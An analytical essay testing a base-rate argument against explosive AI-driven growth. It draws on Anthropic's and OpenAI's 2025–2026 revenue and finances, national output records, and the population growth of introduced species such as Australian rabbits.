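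The first-quarter figure for 2025 is the half-year total minus second-quarter revenue, which Stanciuc (2026) put at $787 million in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*. The fourth-quarter range is inferred from the investment firm InterCapital's run rate of $9 billion for the end of 2025, or $2.25 billion a quarter. If sales rose throughout the fourth quarter, its revenue must have been less than $2.25 billion but more than the third quarter's.

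Revenue for the whole of 2025 was therefore about $4.0 billion to $4.8 billion. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that this was twelve times the 2024 figure, which implies 2024 revenue of about $330 million to $400 million. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion.

Anthropic's run rate is higher still, at about $81 billion on 31 October, up roughly 14% in a month (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). Anthropic calculates it by adding 13 times the last 28 days of usage fees to 12 times a month of subscription fees, so one busy month can raise it a lot. By comparison, four times the third-quarter revenue would be only $68 billion.

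By InterCapital's figures, the run rate was roughly $87 million in January 2024, a level at which most companies would already count as successful. It has risen about 930-fold in less than three years, doubling about every three and a half months. Earned revenue has grown less, but it was still about 40 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2025.

Anthropic's revenue has grown fast, but its growth has not clearly accelerated. Revenue grew by about 85% a quarter on average between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Growth then jumped in the second quarter of 2026 and slowed afterward. Even a constant growth rate is unusual for a company growing so much larger. Figures from the investor ICONIQ suggest that a fast-growing software company usually loses a third to a half of its growth rate each time its revenue doubles. That corresponds to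 a k between 0 and about 0.4 in the equation for self-reinforcing growth. Anthropic's revenue doubled nearly five times between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, so on ICONIQ's pattern its growth rate should have dropped by at least 85%, but it rose.

Anthropic's 2025 revenue of about $4 billion to $5 billion puts it in the same size range as the companies that Mauboussin and Callahan compared with OpenAI. If revenue in the last quarter of 2026 only matches the third, Anthropic will take in about $50 billion that year, ten to thirteen times as much as in 2025. A 39-fold rise takes 5.3 doublings, and Anthropic will have completed about three and a half of them in the first of its five years. To complete the rise by 2030, it would then need to grow 33% to 39% a year for four years. That is far slower than its present growth, but still very fast for a company with $50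 billion in sales.

Anthropic warns in the filing that the growth of its run rate will slow, perhaps sharply. It estimates that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. But the number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. That matches the growth in revenue almost exactly, so the increase doesn't depend on a few customers spending enormous amounts.

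### OpenAI against its own plan

OpenAI has not published accounts of this kind, so its figures come mostly from leaks and statements to investors. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) found that OpenAI's run rate rose from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025. Growth was much faster during 2023, then held at about 3.2 times a year.

OpenAI's plan from autumn 2025 projected that revenue would rise 2.3-fold in 2026, to about $30 billion, then double in 2027 and reach about $100 billion in 2028. By the end of September 2026, the run rate was about $50 billion. That was $20 billion lower than OpenAI had earlier indicated, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). Wheatley attributes the difference to a miscalculation behind previously reported numbers. The mistake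 shows how uncertain a run rate can be when no audited accounts support it.

OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and its quarterly results were running nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, linked the stall to a poorly received model.

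OpenAI is falling short of a newer, more ambitious target, but it is probably ahead of the plan that Mauboussin and Callahan thought so unlikely. If its run rate climbed steadily from about $20 billion at the start of 2026 to $50 billion in September and then stayed there, revenue for the year will be a little under $40 billion, compared with $30 billion in that plan. That would be about ten times 2024 revenue after two of the plan's five years.

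The remaining three years are harder, because OpenAI's revenue must grow about 56% a year to get from just under $40 billion to $145 billion in 2029. If the run rate doesn't change, revenue in 2027 will be $50 billion, and the company will be behind the original plan too.

### Profit and capital

Hanson's premise was about profits, and neither company has yet earned $1 billion in a year under standard accounting. Anthropic had an operating loss, before interest and other financial items, of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). It came much closer to breaking even in the first nine months of 2026, when it lost about $1.3 billion. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but lost $567 million in the third, partly because of expensive short-term computing contracts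 and a $2 billion charitable charge.

Its net loss for those nine months looks far worse, at $104 billion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). An accounting charge made up $94 billion of that. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, and the shares it owed the lenders rose in value with the company. Accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Without the charge, the net loss would still have been about $10 billion.

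Anthropic made about $4 billion over the nine months by its own adjusted measure, which leaves out pay in shares and the charitable charges. It also took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent on operations in the first half of the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers that enough to call the company profitable. However, investors still bear the cost of employees' shares through dilution.

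OpenAI is further from a profit. It burned $8.5 billion of cash in 2025 and projects burning about $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Blake (2026), *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*.

Both companies have also taken in far more than the founders' million dollars. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in March 2026. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it listed and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion net. The listing brought in a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic now needs the money because it has since committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing.

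*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. That is about seven times all the money Anthropic has raised, the same ratio that Cowboy Ventures found for the average unicorn in 2023. Early investors earned a higher multiple, because Anthropic raised most of the money late and at high prices. But even with the most extreme revenue growth on record, the company has not multiplied the total money invested in it a thousandfold.

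### What one or two successes can show

Anthropic's success does not prove that the base rate was wrong, since people cite the company because it succeeded. In February 2026, Mauboussin and Callahan tested OpenAI's forecast, not Anthropic's. A fair count would include every AI company that looked promising in 2023.

Anthropic is less than a year into its five-year period. Counting it as a success anyway, one among 2,230 companies, would raise Laplace's estimate from 0.045% to 0.09%, still below one in 1,000. Even that estimate is too high, because it adds a winner without adding the other private companies of similar size.

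Leaving out private companies also biases the original figure, probably downwards. A company could grow from $2 billion to $100 billion before listing and never appear in the sample while it did so. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the growth described here, and ByteDance is private too. Successful companies tended to list when they were much smaller in earlier decades, so the omission matters most for recent years. But many such companies would have to be missing to change the conclusion. ByteDance, the fastest foreign example Epoch found, grew by about 58% a year from $10 billion to $100 billion, less than the 73% in OpenAI's forecast.

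OpenAI is a better test because analysts singled out its forecast before they knew the result. So far it is doing better than expected from the base rate, but three of the five years remain, and the latest figures are its weakest.

Two companies in the same business grew like this at the same time, which may be the most informative fact here. If each had an independent chance of 0.045%, the chance of both doing so would be about one in five million. Neither has finished its five years, but a shared cause already looks far more likely than coincidence. Demand for AI is the obvious candidate. A base rate counted company by company can't capture a change that lifts a whole industry, which is a real weakness in this case. This doesn't make every AI company's forecast believable, since the companies also compete for the same customers.

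This growth is consistent with Hanson's claim that few ventures earn billions. But it would weaken his argument if someone had used a theory of AI to predict it, because the theory would then have been a better guide than the record of past ventures.

### Whether anyone predicted it

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects AI to transform the economy gradually before any explosion, guessed in an online discussion that large general-purpose AI systems would bring in around $1 billion in 2023. He thought revenue was on track to reach $10 billion over the next two or three years, if not faster, and that the technology of the time could earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year without further progress. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in roughly $17 billion or $18 billion in 2025, so his forecast was roughly right, and if anything a little low.

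The forecast was for a whole industry, though, and did not identify which company would benefit. Single companies had also grown from $1 billion to $10 billion in three years before. Christiano did not forecast the next step, when two companies reached a combined run rate of about $130 billion in 2026.

Christiano mainly wanted to test two views of AI against each other. He expected AI to be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive, so revenue would first have to pass $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. The rival view was that a hard takeoff could begin while AI was still a small business. He represented it by spreading the starting point evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between $10 million and $10 trillion of yearly revenue, a range of six tenfold steps. If revenue reaches $1 billion without a takeoff, two of the six steps have passed, which rules out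 a third of the rival view's probability and shifts the odds towards gradual growth by a factor of 1.5. At $130 billion, just over four steps have passed, and the factor is about 3.2.

Another participant objected that people who expect a hard takeoff never made the prediction Christiano attributed to them. They think the systems now earning money are a different kind of thing from the AI that would take off, so revenue from those systems has no bearing on the question. Christiano replied that a hard takeoff does require earlier AI to have had little impact, because otherwise the world would have changed a great deal before the takeoff began.

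Christiano seems right that very large revenues would count against a hard takeoff from a standing start. The factor of 3.2 is much less well supported. It depends on spreading the probability evenly over a logarithmic scale, and nobody has evidence for that choice. Yudkowsky made the same kind of choice about time in his keyhole argument. If the rival view puts most of its probability above $1 trillion, revenue of $130 billion hardly counts against it.

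### What a revenue chart leaves out

In a May 2026 debate about Anthropic's growth, a sceptic argued that the chart of past revenue is evidence about the future only if somebody explains what is driving the growth. Anthropic's run rate had risen from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion, a 300-fold increase in about three years. Another three years at that pace would bring it to $9 trillion, and three more to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times world output. Something has to stop the trend, and the chart doesn't show what or when. Extending the trend of any steadily growing business eventually gives an impossible figure. A sandwich chain with $4.2 billion in sales, growing at 15% a year, would overtake today's world economy in about 73 years.

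Some participants replied that the level of revenue is informative even if the trend isn't. One estimated that the world spends about $35 trillion a year on knowledge work and guessed that AI is worth six times what customers pay for it. On those figures, AI could replace all of that work while earning about $6 trillion. An AI industry that earned even $1 trillion to $3 trillion and was still growing fast would therefore have to be doing a large part of the world's knowledge work. This is a reasonable argument about what such revenue would mean, but it gives no reason to expect that much revenue, and $130 billion is a small fraction of it.

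The trend pointed to a run rate of $125 billion for Anthropic by the end of 2026, and the sceptic offered to bet that the company would not reach it. If growth continues at October's pace, the run rate will be about $105 billion by then. But Anthropic's leaked projection at the time of the offer was about $150 billion of revenue in 2029. At October's pace, the run rate would pass that level in spring 2027.

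## How often nations grow a thousandfold or keep accelerating

Hanson's second premise is that few nations ever grow a thousandfold or go through long stretches of accelerating growth. Even slow growth produces a thousandfold rise after about 350 years at 2% a year, or 234 years at 3%. An economy that grew by 3% a year from 1790 would have been a thousand times larger by 2024.

The premise needs to be tested separately for a nation's total output (the value of everything it produces in a year), its output per person and its share of world output, because the three have very different histories.

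### Total output

The United States has one of the longest national records of economic output. MeasuringWorth's *What Was the U.S. GDP Then?* joins the official figures, which start in 1929, to estimates by Louis Johnston and Samuel Williamson that go back to 1790. The country produced about $3.6 billion of goods and services in 1790, in 2000 prices. Output passed a thousand times that level in the late 1960s, almost 180 years later, and had reached roughly 4,500 times by 2024.

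Rhode and Sutch warn in *Estimates of National Product Before 1929* that all the early figures rest on fragmentary data collected for other purposes, and that the data get worse further back. Still, the true 1790 figure would have to be more than four times the estimate for the rise to be less than a thousandfold.

American growth slowed over that period. Total output grew by a little over 4% a year between 1790 and 1900, when the population was growing by 2.7% a year. Crestmont Research's *GDP by Decade* (2025) puts growth at 3.3% a year in the first half of the twentieth century, 3.6% in the second half and 2.2% since 2000. Growth in output per person rose from about 1.5% a year in the nineteenth century to 2.4% between 1950 and 1999, but has been only 1.4% a year since then.

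For other countries, most long-run figures come from the economist Angus Maddison, who compiled them from the work of many scholars. In *The World Economy* (2003), he notes that only ten countries had official estimates of national income before the Second World War. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023* extends his work to 169 countries and to 2022, but for most of them yearly figures start around 1950. That record is too short to show a thousandfold rise at any ordinary rate, since growing that much in 72 years takes growth of 10% a year, which no country has sustained for so long.

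| Place and period | Total output | Population | Output per person | Yearly growth in total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1790–2024 | About 4,500-fold | 87-fold | 52-fold | 3.7% |
| US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, 1820–2001 | 679-fold | 30-fold | 22-fold | 3.7% |
| Western Europe, 1820–2001 | 47-fold | 3-fold | 16-fold | 2.1% |
| Finland, 1500–1998 | 694-fold | 17-fold | 40-fold | 1.3% |
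| China, 1952–2023 (official) | 223-fold | 2.5-fold | 91-fold | 7.9% |
| South Korea, 1953–2010 | 50-fold | 2.4-fold | 21-fold | 7.1% |

The figure for Finland comes from Maddison's table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*. Among the nine European countries listed from Austria to Norway, Finland's GDP grew the most between 1500 and 1998, and Italy's grew the least, at 89-fold. Finland needed another 44% after 1998 to reach a thousandfold, so it must be at about that level now, five centuries after 1500.

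China is a modern example of fast growth. Its output in 2023 was 223 times that of 1952, after average growth of 7.9% a year, according to China Daily (2025). It still has to grow about 4.5-fold to reach a thousandfold, which would take until the mid-2050s at 5% a year and until the 2070s at 3%. The official figures may also be too high. Hong Kong Free Press' *China posts 5.2% growth in 2023, worst in decades as recovery stalls* (2024) calls them "eminently political", and Maddison estimated that Chinese output rose about 29-fold between 1952 and 2008, whereas the official growth rates imply nearly 80-fold. On his figures, China is much further from a thousandfold.

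South Korea faces a different limit. FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Republic of Korea* starts in 1953 at $36 billion, in 2021 dollars. For a thousandfold rise, the country's population of about 52 million would have to produce $36 trillion a year, more than the whole United States produces.

### Settler societies

The clearest thousandfold rises all happened in places where large numbers of migrants settled. Maddison's estimates imply that between 1820 and 1998 total output rose about 2,200-fold in Australia, 1,400-fold in New Zealand, 840-fold in Canada and 590-fold in the United States. Singapore had perhaps a thousand inhabitants when the British arrived in 1819 and has about six million today, so its population alone has grown several thousandfold.

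The OECD's *The World Economy* compares the four large settler countries with Western Europe. Between 1820 and 2001, total output rose 679-fold in the settler countries and 47-fold in Western Europe. Most of the difference came from population, which rose about 30-fold in the settler countries and not quite threefold in Western Europe. (The OECD gives 35-fold for the settler countries, but its output figures imply 30.) Output per person, in 1990 prices, was about $1,200 in both in 1820 and had reached $26,943 in the settler countries and $19,256 in Western Europe by 2001. If the settler countries' population had grown only as fast as Western Europe's, their total output would have risen about 65-fold.

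Conquest also makes the 4,500-fold American rise hard to interpret, because the land area of the United States has roughly quadrupled since 1790. The first census left out most Native Americans, so the 1790 figure excludes their output and much of the land that the country later took from them.

Such cases don't contradict Hanson, who wrote "few", because they are only a handful of settler countries and port cities. They also mostly grew at under 4% a year, with people and money arriving from elsewhere, much as start-ups grow on their investors' capital. But they do weaken his argument in one respect, because one very small group did come to dominate a large part of the world economy. About 50,000 colonists lived in England's North American colonies in 1650, roughly 0.01% of humanity. The United States now produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, and about 15% after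 allowing for differences in prices. If the colonists of 1650 produced about as much per head as the rest of the world, their share of world output has since risen more than a thousandfold. That rise took more than three and a half centuries, with output growing only about two percentage points a year faster than in the rest of the world.

### Output per person and share of world output

No country's output per person has risen a thousandfold. *List of regions by past GDP (PPP) per capita*, which also uses Maddison's figures, lists Austria at $425 in the year 1 and $24,131 in 2008, a 57-fold rise. Maddison's lowest figures are about $400 a year, and people can't live on much less. A thousandfold rise from there would mean $400,000 per person, about fifteen times what the settler countries produced in 2001. Output per person in the United States has grown by 2.0% a year since 1900. If that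 rate held, it would reach a thousand times its 1790 level in the 2170s. So Hanson's premise holds without exception for output per person, though partly because no country has had enough time since sustained growth began.

A country's share of world output can't exceed 100%, so it can't rise a thousandfold unless it starts below 0.1%. That rules out every large country. China's State Council puts China's share at 1.7% in 1978, so it could have risen 59-fold at most. It has risen roughly tenfold since then, the biggest shift in economic weight of modern times. Only places that began with a tiny share can increase it a thousandfold, and apart from migrant societies such as Singapore, it is hard to think of any that have. For large countries, the rarity of thousandfold rises in share is weak evidence about explosive growth, because arithmetic alone excludes them.

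### Whether fast growth lasts

The other half of Hanson's premise, about long stretches of acceleration, is easier to test because it doesn't need centuries of data. *Good Policy or Good Luck?* (Easterly, Kremer and colleagues, 1993) compared the growth of output per worker in about 115 countries across the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. Growth in one decade explained less than 10% of the differences in growth in the next. Leaving out the four "Asian tigers" (South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore) and Botswana halved the correlation. In 23 countries, the correlation over thirty-year periods going back to 1870 was 0.12.

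Bad data could also produce a low correlation, since an error that overstates growth in one decade understates it in the next. Easterly and colleagues checked for this by leaving a gap of a year or more between the periods, and the correlation stayed the same or fell. They also found that the usual explanations for growth, such as schooling and political stability, change far too slowly to explain why growth rates are so unstable. Luck explained a good deal of the instability. In the 1980s, for example, a country whose export and import prices moved in its favour by 1% of output a year grew 0.85 percentage points a year faster.

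Countries' relative incomes were much more stable than their growth rates. The correlation between income per person in 1960 and in 1988 was 0.92. Different countries grew fast at different times, and few did so for long enough to change their income ranking.

Short bursts of growth are common, however. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2005), in *Growth Accelerations*, looked for cases where a country's growth in output per person rose by at least 2 percentage points, to 3.5% or more, and stayed there for eight years. They also required output to end above its earlier peak, to exclude recoveries from slumps. Among 106 countries between 1957 and 1992 they found 83 such accelerations, so a typical country had about a 25% chance of starting one in any decade. Growth rose by 4.7 percentage points on average. Jones and Olken, in *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth*, likewise found that even very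 poor countries regularly grow fast for a time.

The count depends on how long the growth has to last. Hausmann and colleagues found 125 accelerations with a five-year test, but only 37 with a ten-year test. They could follow 69 of their 83 cases for another ten years. Output per person kept growing by more than 2% a year in 37 of these, slowed to between zero and 2% in 16, and shrank in the other 16. Most accelerations had no connection with economic reform or political change, and most reforms didn't produce an acceleration.

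Each of these episodes is a single step up to a faster rate. Growth that keeps accelerating requires one step after another, which is far rarer. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, list 28 episodes since 1950 in which output per person grew by more than 6% a year. The median episode lasted nine years, one year longer than the minimum their method allows, and median growth in the period that followed was 2.1% a year, about the world average. Seven episodes were still under way when the data ended. Of the other 21, only two gave way to even faster growth, South Korea's in 1982 and China's in 1991.

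A typical boom therefore only slightly shortens the time a country needs to raise output per person a thousandfold. Nine years at 6.9%, the median rate in these episodes, multiplies output per person by 1.8. A country that then returns to 2.1% growth needs about 313 years in total, compared with 332 without the boom. Taiwan's episode lasted 32 years and multiplied output per person by eight, which is three of the roughly ten doublings needed.

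China came closest to the sustained acceleration that Hanson called rare. Its output per person grew by 4.3% a year from 1968 to 1977, 7.6% from 1977 to 1991 and 8.6% from 1991 to 2010. The growth rate doubled while output per person rose seven- or eightfold, which corresponds to a k of about 1.3 in the equation for self-reinforcing growth. Growth then slowed, whereas anyone who had fitted that equation in 2010 would have projected infinite output per person before 2040.

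### The forecast for China

Pritchett and Summers predicted that slowdown from other countries' records. They estimated how growth per person in one decade depends on growth in the decade before and on income per person, y, at the start:

g<sub>next</sub> = 0.068 + 0.329·g<sub>past</sub> − 0.006·ln(y)

The 0.329 means that if one country has grown three percentage points faster than another, we should expect it to grow only about one point faster in the next decade. China had grown by 9.7% a year per person between 2000 and 2010, and the method forecast 5.0% for 2013 to 2023 and 3.3% for the decade after.

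According to official figures, China's total output grew by about 5.9% a year from 2013 to 2023. The population grew by 0.3% a year, so output per person grew by about 5.6%. The forecast was 0.6 percentage points too low, while extending the old rate would have been 4.1 points too high. Hong Kong Free Press reported that 2023 was China's weakest year of growth since 1990, excluding the pandemic years. If the official figures overstate growth, the forecast may have been even closer.

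That is a good result for an outside view that used nothing about China except its income and past growth. But the International Monetary Fund, whose economists did study China, had predicted growth of 6.5% a year per person for 2014 to 2018, and the result was about 6.4%, so knowledge of China evidently helped over five years. Pritchett and Summers also warned that very fast growth tends to end suddenly, and that China's authoritarian government made an abrupt stop more likely. The decline has been gradual so far. Total output still grew by an official 5.0% in 2024 while the population shrank, so their forecast of 3.3% for the current decade looks too low at this stage.

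One forecast about one country can't validate a method. The wider evidence is stronger, because growth rates tended to move back towards the average in every decade tested. This tendency is weaker for booms than for slumps. Between 1980 and 2011, countries growing faster than average kept about 44% of their lead in the following period, while slow growers kept only 7% of their shortfall.

Countries near the average are much easier to predict. Pritchett and Summers start with Denmark's income per person in 1910 and project it to 2010 at the country's growth rate at the time, 1.9% a year. The result is within about 1% of the true figure, even though the century included two world wars and the arrival of computers. Denmark became about six times richer without any lasting acceleration.

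### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Some researchers who study AI and economic growth argue that a single country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without conquering anyone. Two economies that both grow at 3% a year stay in the same proportion, but if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the leader's proportional lead widens. At 3% growth, a country whose output is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead. If both countries follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings. The leader then produces 128 times as much as its rival, or more than 99% of their combined output.

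But countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy, so if the United States, with about a quarter of world output, cut itself off from trade, the other three-quarters could outgrow it. A leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest this way. Supporters of the argument point out that Britain's share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If America's output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, its share would go from 25% to 73%. Britain's rise took four centuries, though, and stopped at 8%. In Maddison's estimates, no country has produced much more than a third of world output at any time in the last two thousand years.

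Cutting off trade would also be expensive, since no country can make everything it needs. Advanced computer chips, for example, depend on suppliers in many countries. A leading country might still accept a few bad years in return for lasting dominance. But its partners would have reason to worry, because any bloc that outgrew the rest could later split in the same way, with the larger part leaving the smaller behind.

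The historical record is most relevant to whether the leader could keep its technology to itself. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China all grew much faster than the United States for decades, largely by adopting methods already developed in richer countries. But for most of the time since 1820, the gap between rich and poor countries widened, so technology can spread slowly. Among the leading economies, it still spread fast enough that Western Europe, North America and Japan all became rich without any of them leaving the others behind.

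Those who take the argument seriously mostly accept this point. One version is that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, which would mean blocking sales that its own companies want to make. A critic replies that copying has always happened at human speed. If AI systems in one country did research a hundred times faster than people, foreign engineers would still need months or years to take a new product apart and learn how to build it, and by then it would be obsolete. But other countries would have AI systems too, perhaps six months behind, and could use them to copy faster. The value of a six-month lead depends on how fast AI improves in that time, and national growth records contain nothing comparable.

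The records don't show whether AI could make growth accelerate, because people did the research and most of the work in every country studied. A workforce made of machines might grow much faster than those of neighbouring countries. The settler societies are the nearest precedent, and even their population took nearly two centuries to grow thirtyfold.

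## How often species multiply a thousandfold

Hanson claimed that few species, like few nations, ever grow a thousandfold or keep accelerating for long. Taken literally, the first half is false, so the claim is only interesting if it concerns increases that last. Algae that double every day multiply a thousandfold in ten days. After good rains, desert locusts can multiply about twentyfold in a three-month generation, so three generations could give an 8,000-fold rise. Many other insects multiply rapidly every summer and die back by winter.

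### Growth and its limits

When a species is scarce, each animal has plenty of food and space. Births then exceed deaths by a steady percentage, and the population grows exponentially. As numbers rise, food and space run short, disease spreads more easily and predators gather. The simplest description of this is the logistic equation:

dN/dt = r·N·(1 − N/K)

N is the population, r is its growth rate when it is scarce, and K is the carrying capacity, the number of animals the habitat can support. The bracket is close to 1 while N is small and shrinks to zero as N approaches K. From a starting population N<sub>0</sub>, the solution is

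N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N<sub>0</sub> − 1)·e<sup>−rt</sup>)

Suppose 100 animals reach a habitat that can support a million, and their numbers double every year while they are scarce (r = 0.69).

| Year | Population | Population without limits | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 5 | 3,190 | 3,200 | 99% |
| 10 | 92,900 | 102,400 | 83% |
| 15 | 766,000 | 3.3 million | 13% |
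| 20 | 991,000 | 105 million | 0.5% |

The population passes a thousand times its starting size just after year ten, which is possible only because the habitat supports 10,000 times as many animals as arrived. A population already at half its carrying capacity can at most double. Most wild species have had thousands of years to fill their home range, so a lasting thousandfold rise requires either a tiny group in a large new habitat or a thousandfold increase in what the old habitat can support.

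In logistic growth, the percentage growth rate also falls from the start. In real populations it can rise briefly when animals are very scarce, because they find mates more easily as their numbers grow. Ecologists call this the Allee effect. It is more of a danger than a help to newcomers. In some of the models in *Invasion dynamics of super invaders*, a small founding group dies out where a large one would spread.

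### Sudden changes are mostly crashes

The ecologist Sean Anderson and colleagues searched records of more than 600 populations of mammals, birds, fish and insects for "black swans", changes far outside a population's usual ups and downs. They found such events in about 4% of the populations, and almost all were crashes, according to the University of Washington's *Black swan events strike animal populations* (2017). In an earlier version of the analysis, 87% of the events were falls (Anderson, *Variance and extreme events in population ecology*, 2015).

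Science News' *Improbable ‘black swan’ events can devastate animal populations* explains that populations can shrink faster than they can grow, because animals can have only so many young in a year while any number of them can die. In 2015, a bacterial infection killed more than a third of the world's saiga antelopes within days, faster than any saiga population could grow back.

The study's results suggest that sudden, unexpected leaps in population are rare, but the study doesn't measure how often populations grow a thousandfold. An insect that multiplies a thousandfold every summer wouldn't count as a black swan, because that growth is normal for it. A species that grew steadily for a century wouldn't count either. Big leaps are also a poor guide to long-term growth. *Climate change, climatic variation and extreme biological responses* found that moths and butterflies whose most extreme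 year was a population explosion had no better long-term trends than those whose most extreme year was a crash.

Lasting population increases are fairly common if small ones are counted. Daskalova, Myers-Smith and Godlee (2020), in *Rare and common vertebrates span a wide spectrum of population trends*, analysed nearly 10,000 records of vertebrate populations and found that 18% had increased and 15% had declined. Most of those increases would have been far smaller than a thousandfold.

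### Success rates for species in new places

The best figures on how often species undergo large, lasting increases come from species that people have moved to new places. In the 1990s the British ecologist Mark Williamson proposed the "tens rule", which holds that about 10% of introduced species establish themselves in the wild and about 10% of those become pests, or about one in every 100 species introduced. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024) point out in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* that the original analysis covered only small groups of plants in Britain and Australia. Later studies have found much higher rates in many groups.

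| Group | Introduced species that establish | Established species that become invasive | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens rule | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Mammals, worldwide | 79% | 63% | About 50% |
| Birds, worldwide | 50% | 34% | About 17% |
| Fish, mammals and birds moved between Europe and North America | About 50% | About 50% | About 25% |
| Aquatic species in six European countries | 63% | No figure | No figure |
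| Insects | About 10% | No figure | No figure |
| Plants | No figure | 17% by country, 25% by continent | No figure |

The worldwide figures for mammals and birds come from Jeschke (2008), *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*. Jeschke and Strayer (2005) studied the transatlantic species in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, and García-Berthou, Alcaraz and colleagues (2005) studied the aquatic ones. The insect figure is an estimate cited by the US National Academies, and the plant figures are from Pfadenhauer and Bradley. These sources don't all define "invasive" the same way. Jeschke and Strayer define it as spreading, while Pfadenhauer and Bradley use it for species that do harm.

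These rates are probably too high because they leave out failures that nobody recorded, such as a few escaped parakeets that die in their first winter. Databases of start-ups make success look common for the same reason. Daniel Simberloff objects that many failed introductions never get reported, and that tests of the tens rule are inadequate without them.

People also choose which species to move, and they tend to choose hardy ones. About 33% of insects selected to control pests establish themselves, three times the rate for insects in general. People also release many species more than once. Someone released 35 pairs of starlings in Portland, Oregon, around 1890, but they evidently died out, according to *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds*. Starlings now live all over the United States because a release elsewhere succeeded. A count by species records that success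 but leaves out the failure in Portland. In the worldwide data on birds cited in *Invasion dynamics of super invaders*, 744 of 1,466 introductions (51%) failed.

None of these studies counted thousandfold increases directly. An established species can remain at a few hundred animals, and a harmless species that grows a thousandfold from a release of fifty may not be classed as invasive. The invasive share is probably the better guide, since a species that spreads across a country from a small release has nearly always multiplied more than a thousandfold.

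Jeschke and Strayer also found that only about 5% of the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to Europe or North America were ever introduced to the other continent. If a quarter of those spread, about 1.25% of all the native species did, or one in 80. Knowing only that a species has been introduced therefore raises its chance of having spread twentyfold, to one in four.

### Booms that turn into busts

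Some introduced species multiply enormously and then collapse. Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues (2017) reviewed the evidence in *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions* and found that experts disagree about how often this happens. Williamson described such collapses as "not common", while others have called them common. Few populations have reliable long-term records.

Part of the disagreement comes from how ecologists measure a bust. They usually calculate how far the population fell from its highest recorded count. But counts vary from year to year, and the highest is likely to come from an unusually good year or an overcount, so later counts will usually be lower even if nothing has changed. When Strayer and colleagues simulated populations with no underlying bust, they often found one using this method. The error was largest when the data were noisy and the record was short.

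Real busts have many causes. Some invading earthworms appear to decline after eating the leaf litter that had built up on the forest floor. Cordgrass in the Yangtze estuary spread for five years, then declined as the mud it trapped raised the ground above the tides. Quagga mussels, which arrive later and compete better, often replace the related zebra mussels. *Booms, busts and population collapses in invasive ants* (Lester and Gruber, 2016) reports collapses or substantial declines in nearly all the major invasive ant species.

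But a population doesn't always fall when its enemies start killing more of it. In the Hudson River, the yearly death rate of zebra mussels rose from 46% to over 99% in the first twenty years of the invasion, partly because blue crabs learned to eat them. The number of mussels didn't fall, because enough young ones replaced those that died.

Red foxes in Australia are an example of a lasting increase. Settlers released several dozen to a few hundred foxes between 1845 and 1873. *The genetic signature left by the range expansion of red foxes* puts today's population at more than 7.2 million. Even if the settlers released 300, the population has grown more than 24,000-fold, and it has been stable for over eighty years.

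### Rabbits in Australia

The European rabbit's spread across Australia is a well-documented case of rapid population growth in a mammal. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a settler in Victoria, asked relatives in England for rabbits to hunt. They caught six young wild ones and bought seven that villagers had kept in hutches. The rabbits apparently bred on the way, because 24 arrived in Melbourne on Christmas Day. Within three years a newspaper put their numbers in the thousands, according to *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022). By 1865 Austin said he had killed 20,000 on his estate.

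The rabbits spread at about 100 kilometres a year, the fastest rate on record for an introduced mammal. In fifty years they covered an area thirteen times that of their native range in Spain and Portugal. *Rooting Out Invasive Species* attributes much of their success to Australia's mild winters, which let them breed all year.

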